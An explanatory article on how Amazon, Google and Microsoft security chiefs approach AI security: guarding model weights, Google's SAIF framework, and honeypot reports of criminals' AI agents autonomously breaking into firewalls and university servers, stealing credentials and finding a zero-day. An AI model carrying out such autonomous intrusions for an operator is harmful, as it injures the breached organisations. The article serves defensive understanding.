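# Cloud security chiefs at Amazon, Google and Microsoft on securing AI

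## The three security chiefs and what they protect

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. In most companies these include customer records, payroll and the office network. At Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, they also include a good deal of the world's AI, because all three build their own advanced models and run data centres where other developers train models and serve them to users. Three of their CISOs have spoken publicly about AI security while in the job: CJ Moses at Amazon, Phil Venables at Google Cloud until 2025, and Igor Tsyganskiy at Microsoft from 2024.

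The AI developer Anthropic offers its models through all three clouds. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. It instead gave access to a limited group of organisations, which could use the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is another large AI customer of Microsoft. Teams in Microsoft's Cloud + AI group help OpenAI and other developers build and run models, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft transfers a top cybersecurity exec*.

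A thief would most want to take the model weights from such a data centre. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but someone with a stolen copy of its weights could run it without Anthropic's permission. A model can answer questions only while a copy of its weights is in the memory of the computers running it. When those computers belong to a cloud company, the developer relies on that company's security as well as its own.

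### Three careers

Moses was investigating computer crime for the US Air Force in 1997 when he took a 45-day posting at FBI headquarters. According to IT Brew's *Amazon CISO's amazing career journey*, the posting lasted four years because the case he was working on turned out to be Moonlight Maze, a cyber-espionage campaign against the United States. He then joined the FBI full time and looked for more computing power. After more than six months of talks about whether the bureau could use Amazon's new server-rental service, he left for Amazon in 2007 to help build it. He started the cloud service that Amazon runs for US intelligence agencies, served temporarily as CISO of the retail business, and became CISO of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division.

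Since September 2023 Moses has been CISO of Amazon Integrated Security, a company-wide post. He oversees the CISOs of the business lines and sets the standard each must meet, which varies by business. He still held the post on 3 December 2026, when *‘The time to act is now’* (Kelly, 2026) quoted him from AWS's annual conference.

Venables was Google Cloud's first CISO. He joined at the end of 2020 after some two decades at Goldman Sachs, most of them as its security chief, and left in 2025. He has since worked as an investor at Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs security start-ups. His statements as Google Cloud's CISO therefore predate Mythos Preview, and since leaving he has had a stake in a different set of companies.

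Tsyganskiy also came from finance, but he had never been a CISO. He joined Microsoft in September 2023 from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, where he had run the technology behind its investment and trading. He had not been a CISO in his earlier jobs at SAP and Salesforce either, as The Stack's *Microsoft appoints a new CISO amid security shakeup* noted. That December, Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, chose him to replace Bret Arsenault, who had been CISO for 14 years. His first day was 1 January 2024, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new chief security officer*. Microsoft was still dealing with a Chinese theft of US government email from its cloud when he took over, and news of a Russian intrusion broke shortly afterwards, as The Stack's *Microsoft CISO Igor Tsyganskiy* reports.

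In 2025 Microsoft moved him out of its security organisation to report to Scott Guthrie, who heads Cloud + AI. He defends Microsoft's own systems, and the move put him alongside the people who run its data centres and further from those who sell its security products. In 2026 he also became executive vice president of Microsoft Research, taking over from Peter Lee, GeekWire reported. He seems to have kept the older job, since SecurityBrief US gave his title in April 2026 as "Global CISO, EVP Security and Microsoft Research". It is unclear whether he still reports to Guthrie.

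### Who holds the posts now

The titles are easy to confuse, and at Amazon this can obscure who runs cloud security. Stephen Schmidt is the chief security officer, the most senior security title in the company. AWS has its own CISO, Amy Herzog at last report. Moses, whose name appears on Amazon's published threat research, does not directly run security at the cloud division, where outside AI developers keep their models.

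Chris Betz, the CISO of Google Cloud, was CISO of AWS before he joined Google in 2025. He told Poireault (2026), in *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*, that he had already led the CISO team for a year when he received the title, and called the promotion "simply a title change".

Microsoft has the most elaborate arrangement. Tsyganskiy leads a governance council of deputy CISOs, each responsible for a domain such as gaming, government systems or AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push*. He later added a layer of operating CISOs who report directly to him. Geoff Belknap oversees core infrastructure and corporate applications, and Michael Srihari, who like Tsyganskiy came from Bridgewater, runs operations and compliance. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move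 to Strengthen Cyberdefense* adds that Tsyganskiy kept direct control of the intelligence teams and the red teams, which attack Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses.

Hayete Gallot, who has run Microsoft's business of selling security products since February 2026, is outside this structure. She reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who announced her appointment in a message to staff, *Updates in two of our core priorities* (Nadella, 2026). The press sometimes calls her Microsoft's "security chief", so readers may confuse her with Tsyganskiy.

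| Company | Post | Holder | Most recent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chief security officer | Stephen Schmidt | August 2025 |
| Amazon | CISO, Amazon Integrated Security | CJ Moses | 3 December 2026 |
| Amazon | CISO, AWS | Amy Herzog | 2025 |
| Google | CISO, Google Cloud | Chris Betz | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Global CISO | Igor Tsyganskiy | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Head of the security business | Hayete Gallot | July 2026 |

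People often move between these companies. Betz went from Amazon to Google, Gallot went from Google Cloud to Microsoft, and Bell spent 23 years at Amazon before Microsoft hired him. Agreement among security executives at the three firms is therefore slightly weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

### Attackers, decoys and two meanings of "securing AI"

The three security chiefs often mention state-sponsored groups and zero-days. A state-sponsored group is a hacking team that works for a government or has its backing. One example is APT29, which a post under Moses's byline associates with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Such groups sometimes use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. It let an attacker crash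 a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who have since fixed the flaw.

Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. In October and November 2026, some of the activity it recorded came from AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps with little human direction. Criminals were running these agents on ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences by attacking it.

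The ARTEX agents show that "securing AI" can mean two things. One is protecting AI systems from attackers, such as thieves who want a model's weights or outsiders trying to take over a company's own agents. The other is defending everything else, from hospitals to firewalls, against attackers who use AI. In *The CISO's evolving role*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Borkar (2026) divides the CISO's work in roughly this way, into protecting a company's own innovation and modernising its defences against faster threats. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) also lists "secured AI" and "faster defense" as separate aims.

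Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI can be entirely separate. A thief who copies model weights with an employee's stolen password attacks an AI system without using AI, while a criminal whose agent breaks into a school's network uses AI against a victim that may have none. Moses's remarks in December 2026 were about protecting everyone's data. He was urging companies to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers, days after Anthropic reported that an AI model had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum encryption. Kelly quotes him as saying, "Don't drag any further". This advice isn't evidence of how well or how poorly Amazon guards model weights.

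The two jobs sometimes overlap. If somebody stole the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, the theft would immediately endanger everybody else's software. This is the main reason the security of a few data centres matters to people who have never rented a server in one.

### What an executive's word is worth

These executives have access to security data that almost nobody else has. Microsoft processes over 100 trillion signals a day and blocks about 4.5 million new malware attempts, according to *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* (Strazdina, 2025). Amazon's MadPot recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw named PHP2Shell on 17 October 2026, four days before the flaw became public. Academics and journalists have no comparable data, so dismissing the companies' accounts because of their source would mean discarding much of the available evidence.

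They also have security products to sell. Microsoft was taking in about $20 billion a year from security around the time it made Tsyganskiy CISO, according to a company figure in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Hires New CISO in Major Security Shakeup*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026), citing The Information's unnamed sources, reports that in July 2026 Microsoft was cutting back older security products and developing more AI ones, partly to capture money that was going to Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment. A company that sells such products benefits when its customers fear AI-powered hacking, whether or not the fear is justified.

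Uren (2026) goes further in *Microsoft's Forgoes Its Secure Future*, reading Nadella's message about Gallot as a sign that Microsoft now cared less about making secure products than about selling security products. One message is weak evidence for that. Nadella emphasised product adoption and customer growth, but he also praised Bell's work on the Secure Future Initiative, the company-wide programme to repair Microsoft's security after serious breaches. Gallot is also responsible for the product business, while Tsyganskiy is responsible for defending Microsoft itself. Uren's suspicion is a better reason to question claims from the sales side than to question everything Microsoft publishes.

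The chiefs' statements often combine inside knowledge with commercial interest. In April 2026 Tsyganskiy said that Mythos Preview had shown "substantial improvements compared to previous models" on CTI-REALM, a security benchmark. He could say so because Microsoft had access to the model when few others did. But Microsoft was also a partner in Anthropic's project, a sales channel for the model, and the author of the benchmark. Microsoft made the benchmark open source, which makes the claim somewhat more credible because anyone else with access to the model can rerun the test.

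Big totals are hard to check. Nobody outside Microsoft can verify its count of 100 trillion signals, and it is unclear what counts as one. A report of a particular flaw is much better evidence, because the software's maker can confirm or dispute it. Percentages fall somewhere in between. Extortion or ransomware drove at least 52% of attacks with a known motive, and espionage alone only 4%, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). Those figures leave out attacks whose motive investigators could not establish and attacks nobody noticed. Spies try hard to avoid notice, so the real share of espionage could well be higher.

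The sources differ in how directly they reflect the chiefs' own views. Moses's comments to a reporter are his own, but the posts under his byline mostly present the findings of a team, Amazon Threat Intelligence, so they are weaker evidence of what he personally thinks. Microsoft described its 2025 Digital Defense Report as "written with" Tsyganskiy. Two other executives, Tanmay Ganacharya and Wes Malaby, signed the online summary of the 2026 edition, so its claims should be attributed to them and to Microsoft rather than to Tsyganskiy.

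## Phil Venables on shared frameworks and protecting model weights

Phil Venables thinks most of AI security is applying existing security practices to new assets. An AI system consists of software and data running on servers, and companies have spent decades learning to protect all three. When Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a published set of risks and controls for AI systems, he said that "many of the risks of AI can be managed" by basic measures, according to Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023). He added that Google had found securing AI to be a lot like managing access to data.

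Venables explained his reasoning more fully on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, after leaving Google. He thinks people who discuss AI security quickly get stuck on individual attacks, such as data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and prompt injection (feeding a model text that makes it misbehave). He expects thousands of such techniques to appear over the years, too many to answer one at a time. He would rather choose a few broad classes of control that each block many attacks.

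While still at Google, Venables named three areas of risk in Computer Weekly's *Inside Google Cloud's secure AI framework*. Software lifecycle risk comes from how a company builds and updates a system, and from the components it takes from others. Data governance means knowing where a model's data came from, whether anyone has altered it and who may use it. Operational risk begins once people are using the system, and Google's measures against it include Model Armor, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. By 2026 Venables had added two more areas: identity and access, and testing. Engineers usually test ordinary software when they change it, but an AI system's behaviour can drift, so he wants its tests to run continuously.

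Agents are the hardest case for his view. Venables thinks an agent could borrow the permissions of the person it works for, have its own, or get temporary ones that expire with the task, depending on the setting. He compares the present to the early commercial internet, when companies had browsers and firewalls but no settled way of fitting them together. In Curiouser & Curiouser's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI, Agents*, a 2026 podcast interview, he still recommended an old remedy, which is to put limits in the systems an agent uses, much as banks put circuit breakers around trading algorithms. But he doesn't claim that this will control billions of agents dealing with one another. He expects something like a stock-market flash crash among agents within about a year, and says people can only nudge a complex system.

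Venables used part of that interview to promote start-ups his firm has backed, several of which sell security agents. He also said that multi-factor login, separated networks and tight access limits protect even against attackers who use AI, provided that companies apply them consistently. This advice is more credible because it does little for his investments. He is less impartial about SAIF, since he helped to launch it and the host of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast introduced him as a senior adviser to Google Cloud.

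Venables also argued that companies should share what they learn. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, he urged AI companies to disclose flaws in their products once they had fixed them (Venables, 2024). He was then Google Cloud's CISO, and Google's researchers had found previously unknown flaws in Vertex AI, the company's platform for building and running models. They then examined another large cloud company's service, found similar flaws in the part that customers use to tune models, and reported them. If Google had kept the research to itself, the other company's customers would probably have stayed exposed for longer.

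### What SAIF contains

Venables and Royal Hansen, another Google security executive, introduced SAIF in a June 2023 blog post, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). The post, on Google's blog, put theft of the model first in its list of risks and set out six elements:

1. Extend existing protections to AI. Developers already screen web forms for hidden database commands, for example, and can adapt the technique to prompts.
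2. Include AI in threat detection, by watching models' inputs and outputs for anything unusual.
3. Automate defences, because attackers will use AI to work on a larger scale.
4. Use consistent controls across the organisation.
5. Keep adjusting the controls in response to incidents, user feedback and red-team exercises.
6. Assess each AI system's risks as part of the business process it serves.

A company could say it followed all six without naming a specific measure. Google has since added a map of 15 risks to SAIF, showing where each arises and which controls reduce it, and a second version covers agents. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a technical paper by Curry and Beanish from December 2025, sorts the controls into six domains.

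| Domain | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Data | Removing poisoned or sensitive records before training |
| Infrastructure | Limiting who can reach models and weights; keeping an inventory of them |
| Model | Screening prompts and answers; training the model to resist hostile inputs |
| Application | Limiting what users and agents may do |
| Assurance | Red teaming, threat detection, incident response |
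| Governance | Risk management, internal policies, staff education |

For each control they describe, Curry and Beanish separate what Google does for every customer from what the customer "should consider" adding.

### A stolen login and a weights file

Suppose a company has trained its own model on Google Cloud and keeps the weights as a file in cloud storage. An intruder has an employee's password and wants to copy the file.

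Google encrypts stored files by default, which protects model weights if someone steals a disk. But the storage service decrypts the file for any account with permission to read it, so an intruder who has taken over such an account gets a readable copy.

Multi-factor login is the first real obstacle, since a password alone won't open the account. If the intruder gets around it, perhaps by tricking the employee into approving the login, the next obstacle is the account's permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, each account can reach only what its owner's job requires. A payroll employee doesn't need to read model weights, so an intruder using that employee's account shouldn't be able to reach them.

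An engineer who works on the model may well have permission to read its weights, and an intruder using the engineer's account would have the same permission. Google also offers a virtual perimeter around the projects that hold sensitive models, which can stop the intruder from sending the weights to a service outside it. Curry and Beanish recommend the perimeter against malicious insiders and hijacked machines.

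Detecting an intruder depends on the logs. By default, Google Cloud records administrators' actions and any requests blocked by its security policies. Logs of who read which data are optional, so an intruder who succeeds in reading the file may leave no trace unless the company has switched them on. Even a complete log is useful only if a person or program checks it in time.

Of these measures, only the encryption and the basic logs are on by default. The customer has to set the permissions, define the perimeter and turn on the data-access logs, so it can still lose its model weights to a stolen password even if its platform offers every SAIF control.

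Some attacks remain possible even if it does all this. Someone using an administrator's account may be able to change the perimeter. Google would log the change, but the weights could be stolen before anyone read the log entry. An intruder could also alter the model inside the perimeter instead of copying it. Google's list of SAIF risks includes tampering with weights and code, and Google warns that a backdoor in a model's architecture can survive complete retraining. Flaws in the platform, like those in Vertex AI, could let an attacker bypass the customer's settings.

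For highly sensitive work, Google also sells computing with hardware that encrypts the weights in memory while the model runs, so that its own cloud administrators can't read them. Customers can require Google staff to get approval before accessing their data. These options protect a developer from its cloud provider, but they do much less against an intruder using the account of one of the developer's own engineers.

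All of this concerns Google's customers. Venables told Computer Weekly that the teams building Gemini, Google's family of models, also follow SAIF, but outsiders have no easy way to check. Google's advice to customers has also shifted a little since he left. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Curry and Chuvakin (2026) recommend that organisations move their focus from protecting the model to cleaning up the data that feeds it. This is reasonable for a company that rents Gemini and has no valuable weights of its own, but a developer with an advanced model would be unwise to focus less on protecting it.

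### From Google's framework to an industry coalition

In July 2024 Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body that develops shared guidance. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, list Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among the founders, along with eight other companies. OASIS Open, an international standards consortium, hosts the coalition. All three of the largest cloud companies have backed the project, although being listed as a founder is little evidence of how much work a company does for it.

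CoSAI began with three areas of work. One was the software supply chain, including ways to trace where a model came from and who has handled it. Another was a guide to what defenders should invest in as models get better at hacking. The third was governance, for which the coalition planned a shared list of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. The charter excludes misinformation, bias and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages, according to DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024), so a company could follow CoSAI's guidance and still sell a model that helps criminals.

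*Signing ML Artifacts*, a CoSAI paper that Google co-wrote, deals with one part of the supply-chain problem. The developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a model file so that anyone who receives the file can check that nobody has changed it since. Signing helps against tampering but doesn't stop copying, because a stolen file still has a valid signature.

In September 2025 Google donated SAIF material to CoSAI, which was then 14 months old. Venables later simplified this history on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, saying that Google had handed SAIF to an open foundation "to create" the coalition. CoSAI's members had agreed to work together well before Google gave up sole control of that material.

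### How secure are the weights?

In the Computer Weekly interview, Venables placed model weights under the software lifecycle, as something a company builds and updates. By 2026 he was listing them under data governance, next to training and test data. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more useful for thinking about theft, since a company that can keep track of a sensitive database has many of the skills it needs to guard a weights file.

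Those skills must be stronger against more capable thieves. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study of weight theft that defined five security levels. A developer at level 1 can usually stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professionals who make opportunistic attempts. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and level 5 should withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND thanked Venables as one of the experts it consulted, but noted that not all of them supported every conclusion.

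If a company set them up carefully, the SAIF controls in the example above would probably stop most thieves at level 2 and some at level 3. But a state could bribe the engineer or use a zero-day against the cloud platform, and many of the controls wouldn't stop it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most AI developers at level 2 or 3. It estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and a huge investment, which companies have little commercial reason to make, and concludes that governments will probably have to help. The summary of the post is undated, so developers may have improved since.

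The companies' early public promises were much vaguer than RAND's levels. In *How to build a secure foundation for American leadership in AI*, Dahut and Venables (2023) said that Google had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed them too. All three promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, but the commitments specified no security level, so a company could honour them and still have far weaker security than it would need to stop a determined state.

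CJ Moses's advice on encryption and Igor Tsyganskiy's comments on Mythos Preview's test results don't show how Amazon or Microsoft guards model weights. Venables's views can't show this either, because he spoke for a competitor. He has also pointed to a different body for guarding weights, the Frontier Model Forum, where the leading AI developers work together on protecting their most advanced models.

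One of his arguments, if correct, makes weight theft somewhat less alarming. He told Curiouser & Curiouser that weaker models had also been able to find many of the flaws that Mythos Preview discovered, and that anyone relying on restricted access to such models would be disappointed. On this view, a thief gains only a head start, which ends when comparable models become freely available. But he was describing what people learned after the fact, and a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. A thief with even a few months' head start could do serious damage if most of the world's software were still unpatched.

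### Do voluntary frameworks work?

A company that writes its own security rules can pick ones it already meets, drop them without penalty, and avoid outside checks. CoSAI's founders acknowledged that it had no legal force. "It's not an executive order, it's not a regulation," Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said at the launch, according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024). Many members already had their own standards or were writing them, so joining may have changed little about what they did.

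Defenders of voluntary frameworks reply that shared controls spread faster than laws. Google published SAIF in June 2023, and thirteen months later 14 companies, several of them direct competitors, had formed a coalition on AI security. Earlier, Google's internal system for checking every user and device, instead of trusting anyone on the office network, had led to the "zero trust" principles that many companies now follow. Cloud companies can also build a control into their platforms, so that customers inherit it without reading a framework. Venables calls this "shift down" and wants it for agents in particular.

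Companies took thirteen months to sign up, but that doesn't show how many customers have put a perimeter around their weights. Building controls into platforms is a better argument, though it applies only to controls that are on by default, and most of the controls that would have stopped the intruder in the example are optional.

Venables's favourite example also supports the critics. He says banks handle AI risk unusually well because they already have teams that validate models, along with experienced lawyers and compliance staff, and that such structure is rare elsewhere. He credits their long use of algorithms. But banks are also among the most heavily regulated companies in the world, which probably helps explain the size of their compliance departments.

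Outside audits offer a middle way, letting someone other than the company examine the evidence under standards that are not law. Venables has worked with the AI Underwriting Company on one of these, AIUC-1, a set of controls that audit firms can check as part of SOC 2, a common type of security audit. When Google launched SAIF, it promised to help develop another, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can seek certification for. An auditor can confirm that a perimeter exists and that logging is on. Certifying that the weights would survive an attack by a capable state is much harder, and the best test would be to have a very good team try to steal them.

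For everyday security, the defenders of voluntary frameworks have a good case. A company that loses its customers' data is harmed by the mistake, so it has reason to adopt good advice. Theft of model weights is different because much of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with the developer, and a promise that outsiders can't check does little to protect them.

### Chris Betz's change of emphasis

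Chris Betz, who now holds Venables's old job, keeps the foundations but worries more about speed. Betz (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, says Google began its own AI defence programme with a traditional security measure, reducing the number of places an attacker could reach. He also writes that companies can no longer rely on manual defences, and he told Zorz (2026), in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*, that human reaction time is no longer "a viable baseline" against hacking agents. In the early guide *Secure AI Framework Approach*, Google wanted humans to stay involved in important decisions, including how to respond to a threat. Betz would let agents act first if a person can understand any defensive decision within 60 seconds and reverse it within 30. But he still ranks the human expert above the model, and told Poireault that a weaker model with a good expert and a good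 harness, the software that directs the model's work, beats the best model without them.

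## CJ Moses on state hackers and criminals who use AI

Chris Betz's view that a good expert matters more than a good model applies to attackers too. In early 2026 CJ Moses's team at Amazon described a hacker with plenty of AI but little expertise. The hacker broke into hundreds of firewalls but failed against most victims with decent defences. In a post under Moses's byline, Amazon concluded that the attacker's "advantage lies in AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". It therefore recommended security fundamentals, such as prompt patching, good passwords and separated networks, as the most effective defence.

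Moses had given AI a little more credit in June 2025, when he told Jessica Lyons of The Register that Amazon was tracking 30 to 35 percent more threat groups than eight months earlier. He attributed the rise to people who can't program but can use agents or AI-written code. He called them a new generation of "script kiddies", an old insult for hackers who run other people's tools without understanding them, but said AI was making them better at it. Amy Herzog, the CISO of Amazon's cloud division, takes a similar view. She discussed on the FBI podcast Ahead of the Threat how AI turns bad hackers into mediocre ones and why doing the basics is still the best protection.

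Events later in 2026 were harder on the claim about skill than on the advice about fundamentals.

### What Amazon can see

MadPot, Amazon's network of fake servers called honeypots, has tens of thousands of sensors. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a honeypot, so almost any visitor is suspicious, and Amazon can watch them without endangering a customer. AWS also uses information from security companies, government agencies and customers who agree to share data.

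The decoys are particularly good at showing when an attack begins. In 2025 they detected attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before it was publicly disclosed, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. The same attacker also had a Cisco zero-day, and Moses attributed the campaign to a highly resourced group, CyberScoop reported.

MadPot also measures how quickly attackers act. Moses told Lyons that attackers used to scan a new vulnerable decoy within 90 seconds and try to take it over within three minutes. By mid-2025 they were trying almost immediately. He attributed the change to chains of agents, in which one agent finds a flaw and passes it to another to exploit. His explanation is less certain than the speedup itself, because an ordinary script can also react within seconds.

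Amazon's count of hundreds of millions of MadPot interactions a day is much less informative. One person running a scanning program can cause millions of them, while a spy who emails one engineer causes none. The count can also rise because Amazon adds decoys, and it doesn't measure how many real companies an attacker has breached.

The same caution applies to a figure from December 2026, when Amazon said that attempts to attack AI systems had risen by about 800% in six months (Boero, 2026, *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*). Herzog published that research, according to Faisal (2026) in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*. It included an agent that took 94 actions in under 13 minutes without a syntax error, but against a decoy that Amazon had built to let it in.

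### Six hundred firewalls

FortiGate firewalls stand between an organisation's network and the internet, and many also let staff connect from home. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, probably seeking money, and knows of no link to a government.

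The firewalls' owners had left the management login open to the internet, with a weak password and no second factor, and the attacker tried commonly reused passwords until one worked. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker then copied the firewall's settings, which contained recoverable staff passwords and a map of the network behind it. At several organisations the attacker took the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay.

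The attacker used AI at every stage, drawing on at least two commercial services. One was the main tool for planning and programming, and it produced attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. AI also helped write scripts that decrypted and sorted the stolen settings, and a program that surveyed each victim's network and ranked the targets. The attacker used a second service for help moving through a particular network. In one case they gave it a current victim's entire internal network layout, along with working passwords, and asked for a way into the machines they couldn't reach.

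The code was clumsy. Its comments only repeated function names, its author had put more effort into formatting than functionality, and it failed on unusual inputs. Even so, Amazon says so many custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced team.

The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, and couldn't work out why an exploit had failed. Some victims had patched their software or closed the ports the exploits required. The notes described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker moved on to an easier target when defences were strong.

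This is good evidence, because Amazon found the plans and notes on a public server where the attacker had left them unencrypted. But some of the 600 firewalls belonged to the same organisation, and Amazon doesn't say how many others the attacker tried and failed to enter. Criminals could also automate password guessing long before they had chatbots. AI probably helped more after the break-ins, when the attacker had to make sense of hundreds of unfamiliar networks. Multi-factor login would probably have kept the attacker out of most of them.

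### Agents that choose the next step

The FortiGate attacker still had to follow the plan, but on ARTEX, the open-source program for testing defences, agents do much of that work themselves. According to Arete, a security company, the agents need little further help once someone has set a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX's developer has removed the original public copy, but that doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

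From 3 October to 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent MadPot decoys requests that included their operating memory, the running record an agent keeps of its task, which let Amazon read about the campaigns they were working on. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that in some of these campaigns, criminals were stealing access keys to AI models and using them to power their own agents. Others were attacking cryptocurrency exchanges. These findings fit the claim about scale fairly well, since the agents were busy but careless enough to send their records to decoys.

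Amazon's next case fits less well. On 20 November 2026 the company reported that agents running on Cairn, another open-source testing program, had found a zero-day on their own. Moses published the report, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). Like the FortiGate post, the report presents the work of Amazon Threat Intelligence.

Amazon had found the attacker's Cairn server on 10 September, open to the internet and without a login, so investigators could read its whole history. The attacker had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and one instruction, to "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on a machine. Moses said the agents then planned and adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step" (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to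 discover apparent zero-day*).

The campaign lasted about 48 hours, and most of it failed. The agents worked on one university's database for 16 hours and 148 steps without getting in. On another server, they tried over 30,000 password combinations for about 80 usernames for more than six hours, and none worked. Then they tried MONAI Label, a program that helps researchers label medical images, and found that its upload feature let them write files in places that should have been off limits.

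The agents went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Reed (2026) pointed out in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that they gained full control of the machine in a later session, although some coverage implied that they had done so in those 11 minutes. The operator also had the agents target a second university. Greig reports that the attacker used the same flaw there, but Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) says that Amazon inferred this.

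Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it could find no earlier fix or mention of it. It has only moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, a clock set to Chinese time and the choice of targets. An attacker can fake the language and the clock, and an attacker linked to China does not necessarily work for its government.

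The Cairn case weakens the claim about skill. The FortiGate attacker got stuck when the plan stopped working, whereas the Cairn agents changed their own plan and found a flaw that no public database listed. But this is limited evidence, because the flaw was of a familiar type and in a specialist program that has probably had less scrutiny than a commercial firewall. It's also unclear how skilled the operator was, and a good hacker might have found the same flaw more slowly.

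The advice about fundamentals holds up better. No patch existed for the flaw, so patching quickly couldn't have helped. But the agents failed to get past the passwords, and they also failed with Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021 that patching fixes. A university can limit the damage from an unknown flaw by keeping research software off the open internet and separating it from its other systems. Moses also warned that agents like these can finish before many security teams have looked at the first alert. Fundamentals that depend on a person responding in time are therefore less useful than they were.

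Amazon has other evidence that agents are technically capable. In a company test, AWS's penetration-testing agent, given a one-line hint for each flaw, exploited 33 of 37 recently disclosed flaws. The result supports quick patching, since the makers had already disclosed those flaws, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly adds scale.

The way Amazon finds its cases may also make attackers look less skilled than they are. The FortiGate attacker left files on a public server, the Cairn operator didn't set a password, and the ARTEX agents sent their records to decoys. Amazon learned so much because of this carelessness, and hackers who use AI but cover their tracks would be much less likely to appear in its reports.

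### Google's evidence

Google competes with Amazon and has its own data, so its findings are a useful check on Amazon's. In May 2026, less than three months after the FortiGate campaign ended, Google reported that criminals planned to use a zero-day exploit, probably built with AI, against many victims at once, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Some criminals were therefore probably already getting technical skill from AI as well as scale.

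Google's researchers described Cairn three days before Amazon did. Greig reported that they had seen it in intrusions at American aerospace companies and, like Amazon, said it could start from a target's address and reach the attacker's goal. A spy would usually care more about an aerospace company than a university's image-labelling server, so Google's cases make Cairn look more serious than Amazon's case does alone.

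Wiz, a Google-owned cloud security company, saw "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over three weeks in November 2026. But McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, also call the attacks noisy, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. In December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent looking for cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

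The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes such attacks as the work of "super intelligence", though the traits it lists are more modest: fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. The FBI says that campaigns since October have hit organisations in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement.

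### State-sponsored groups

Many of the reports under Moses's byline are about state hacking campaigns, most of which apparently had little to do with AI.

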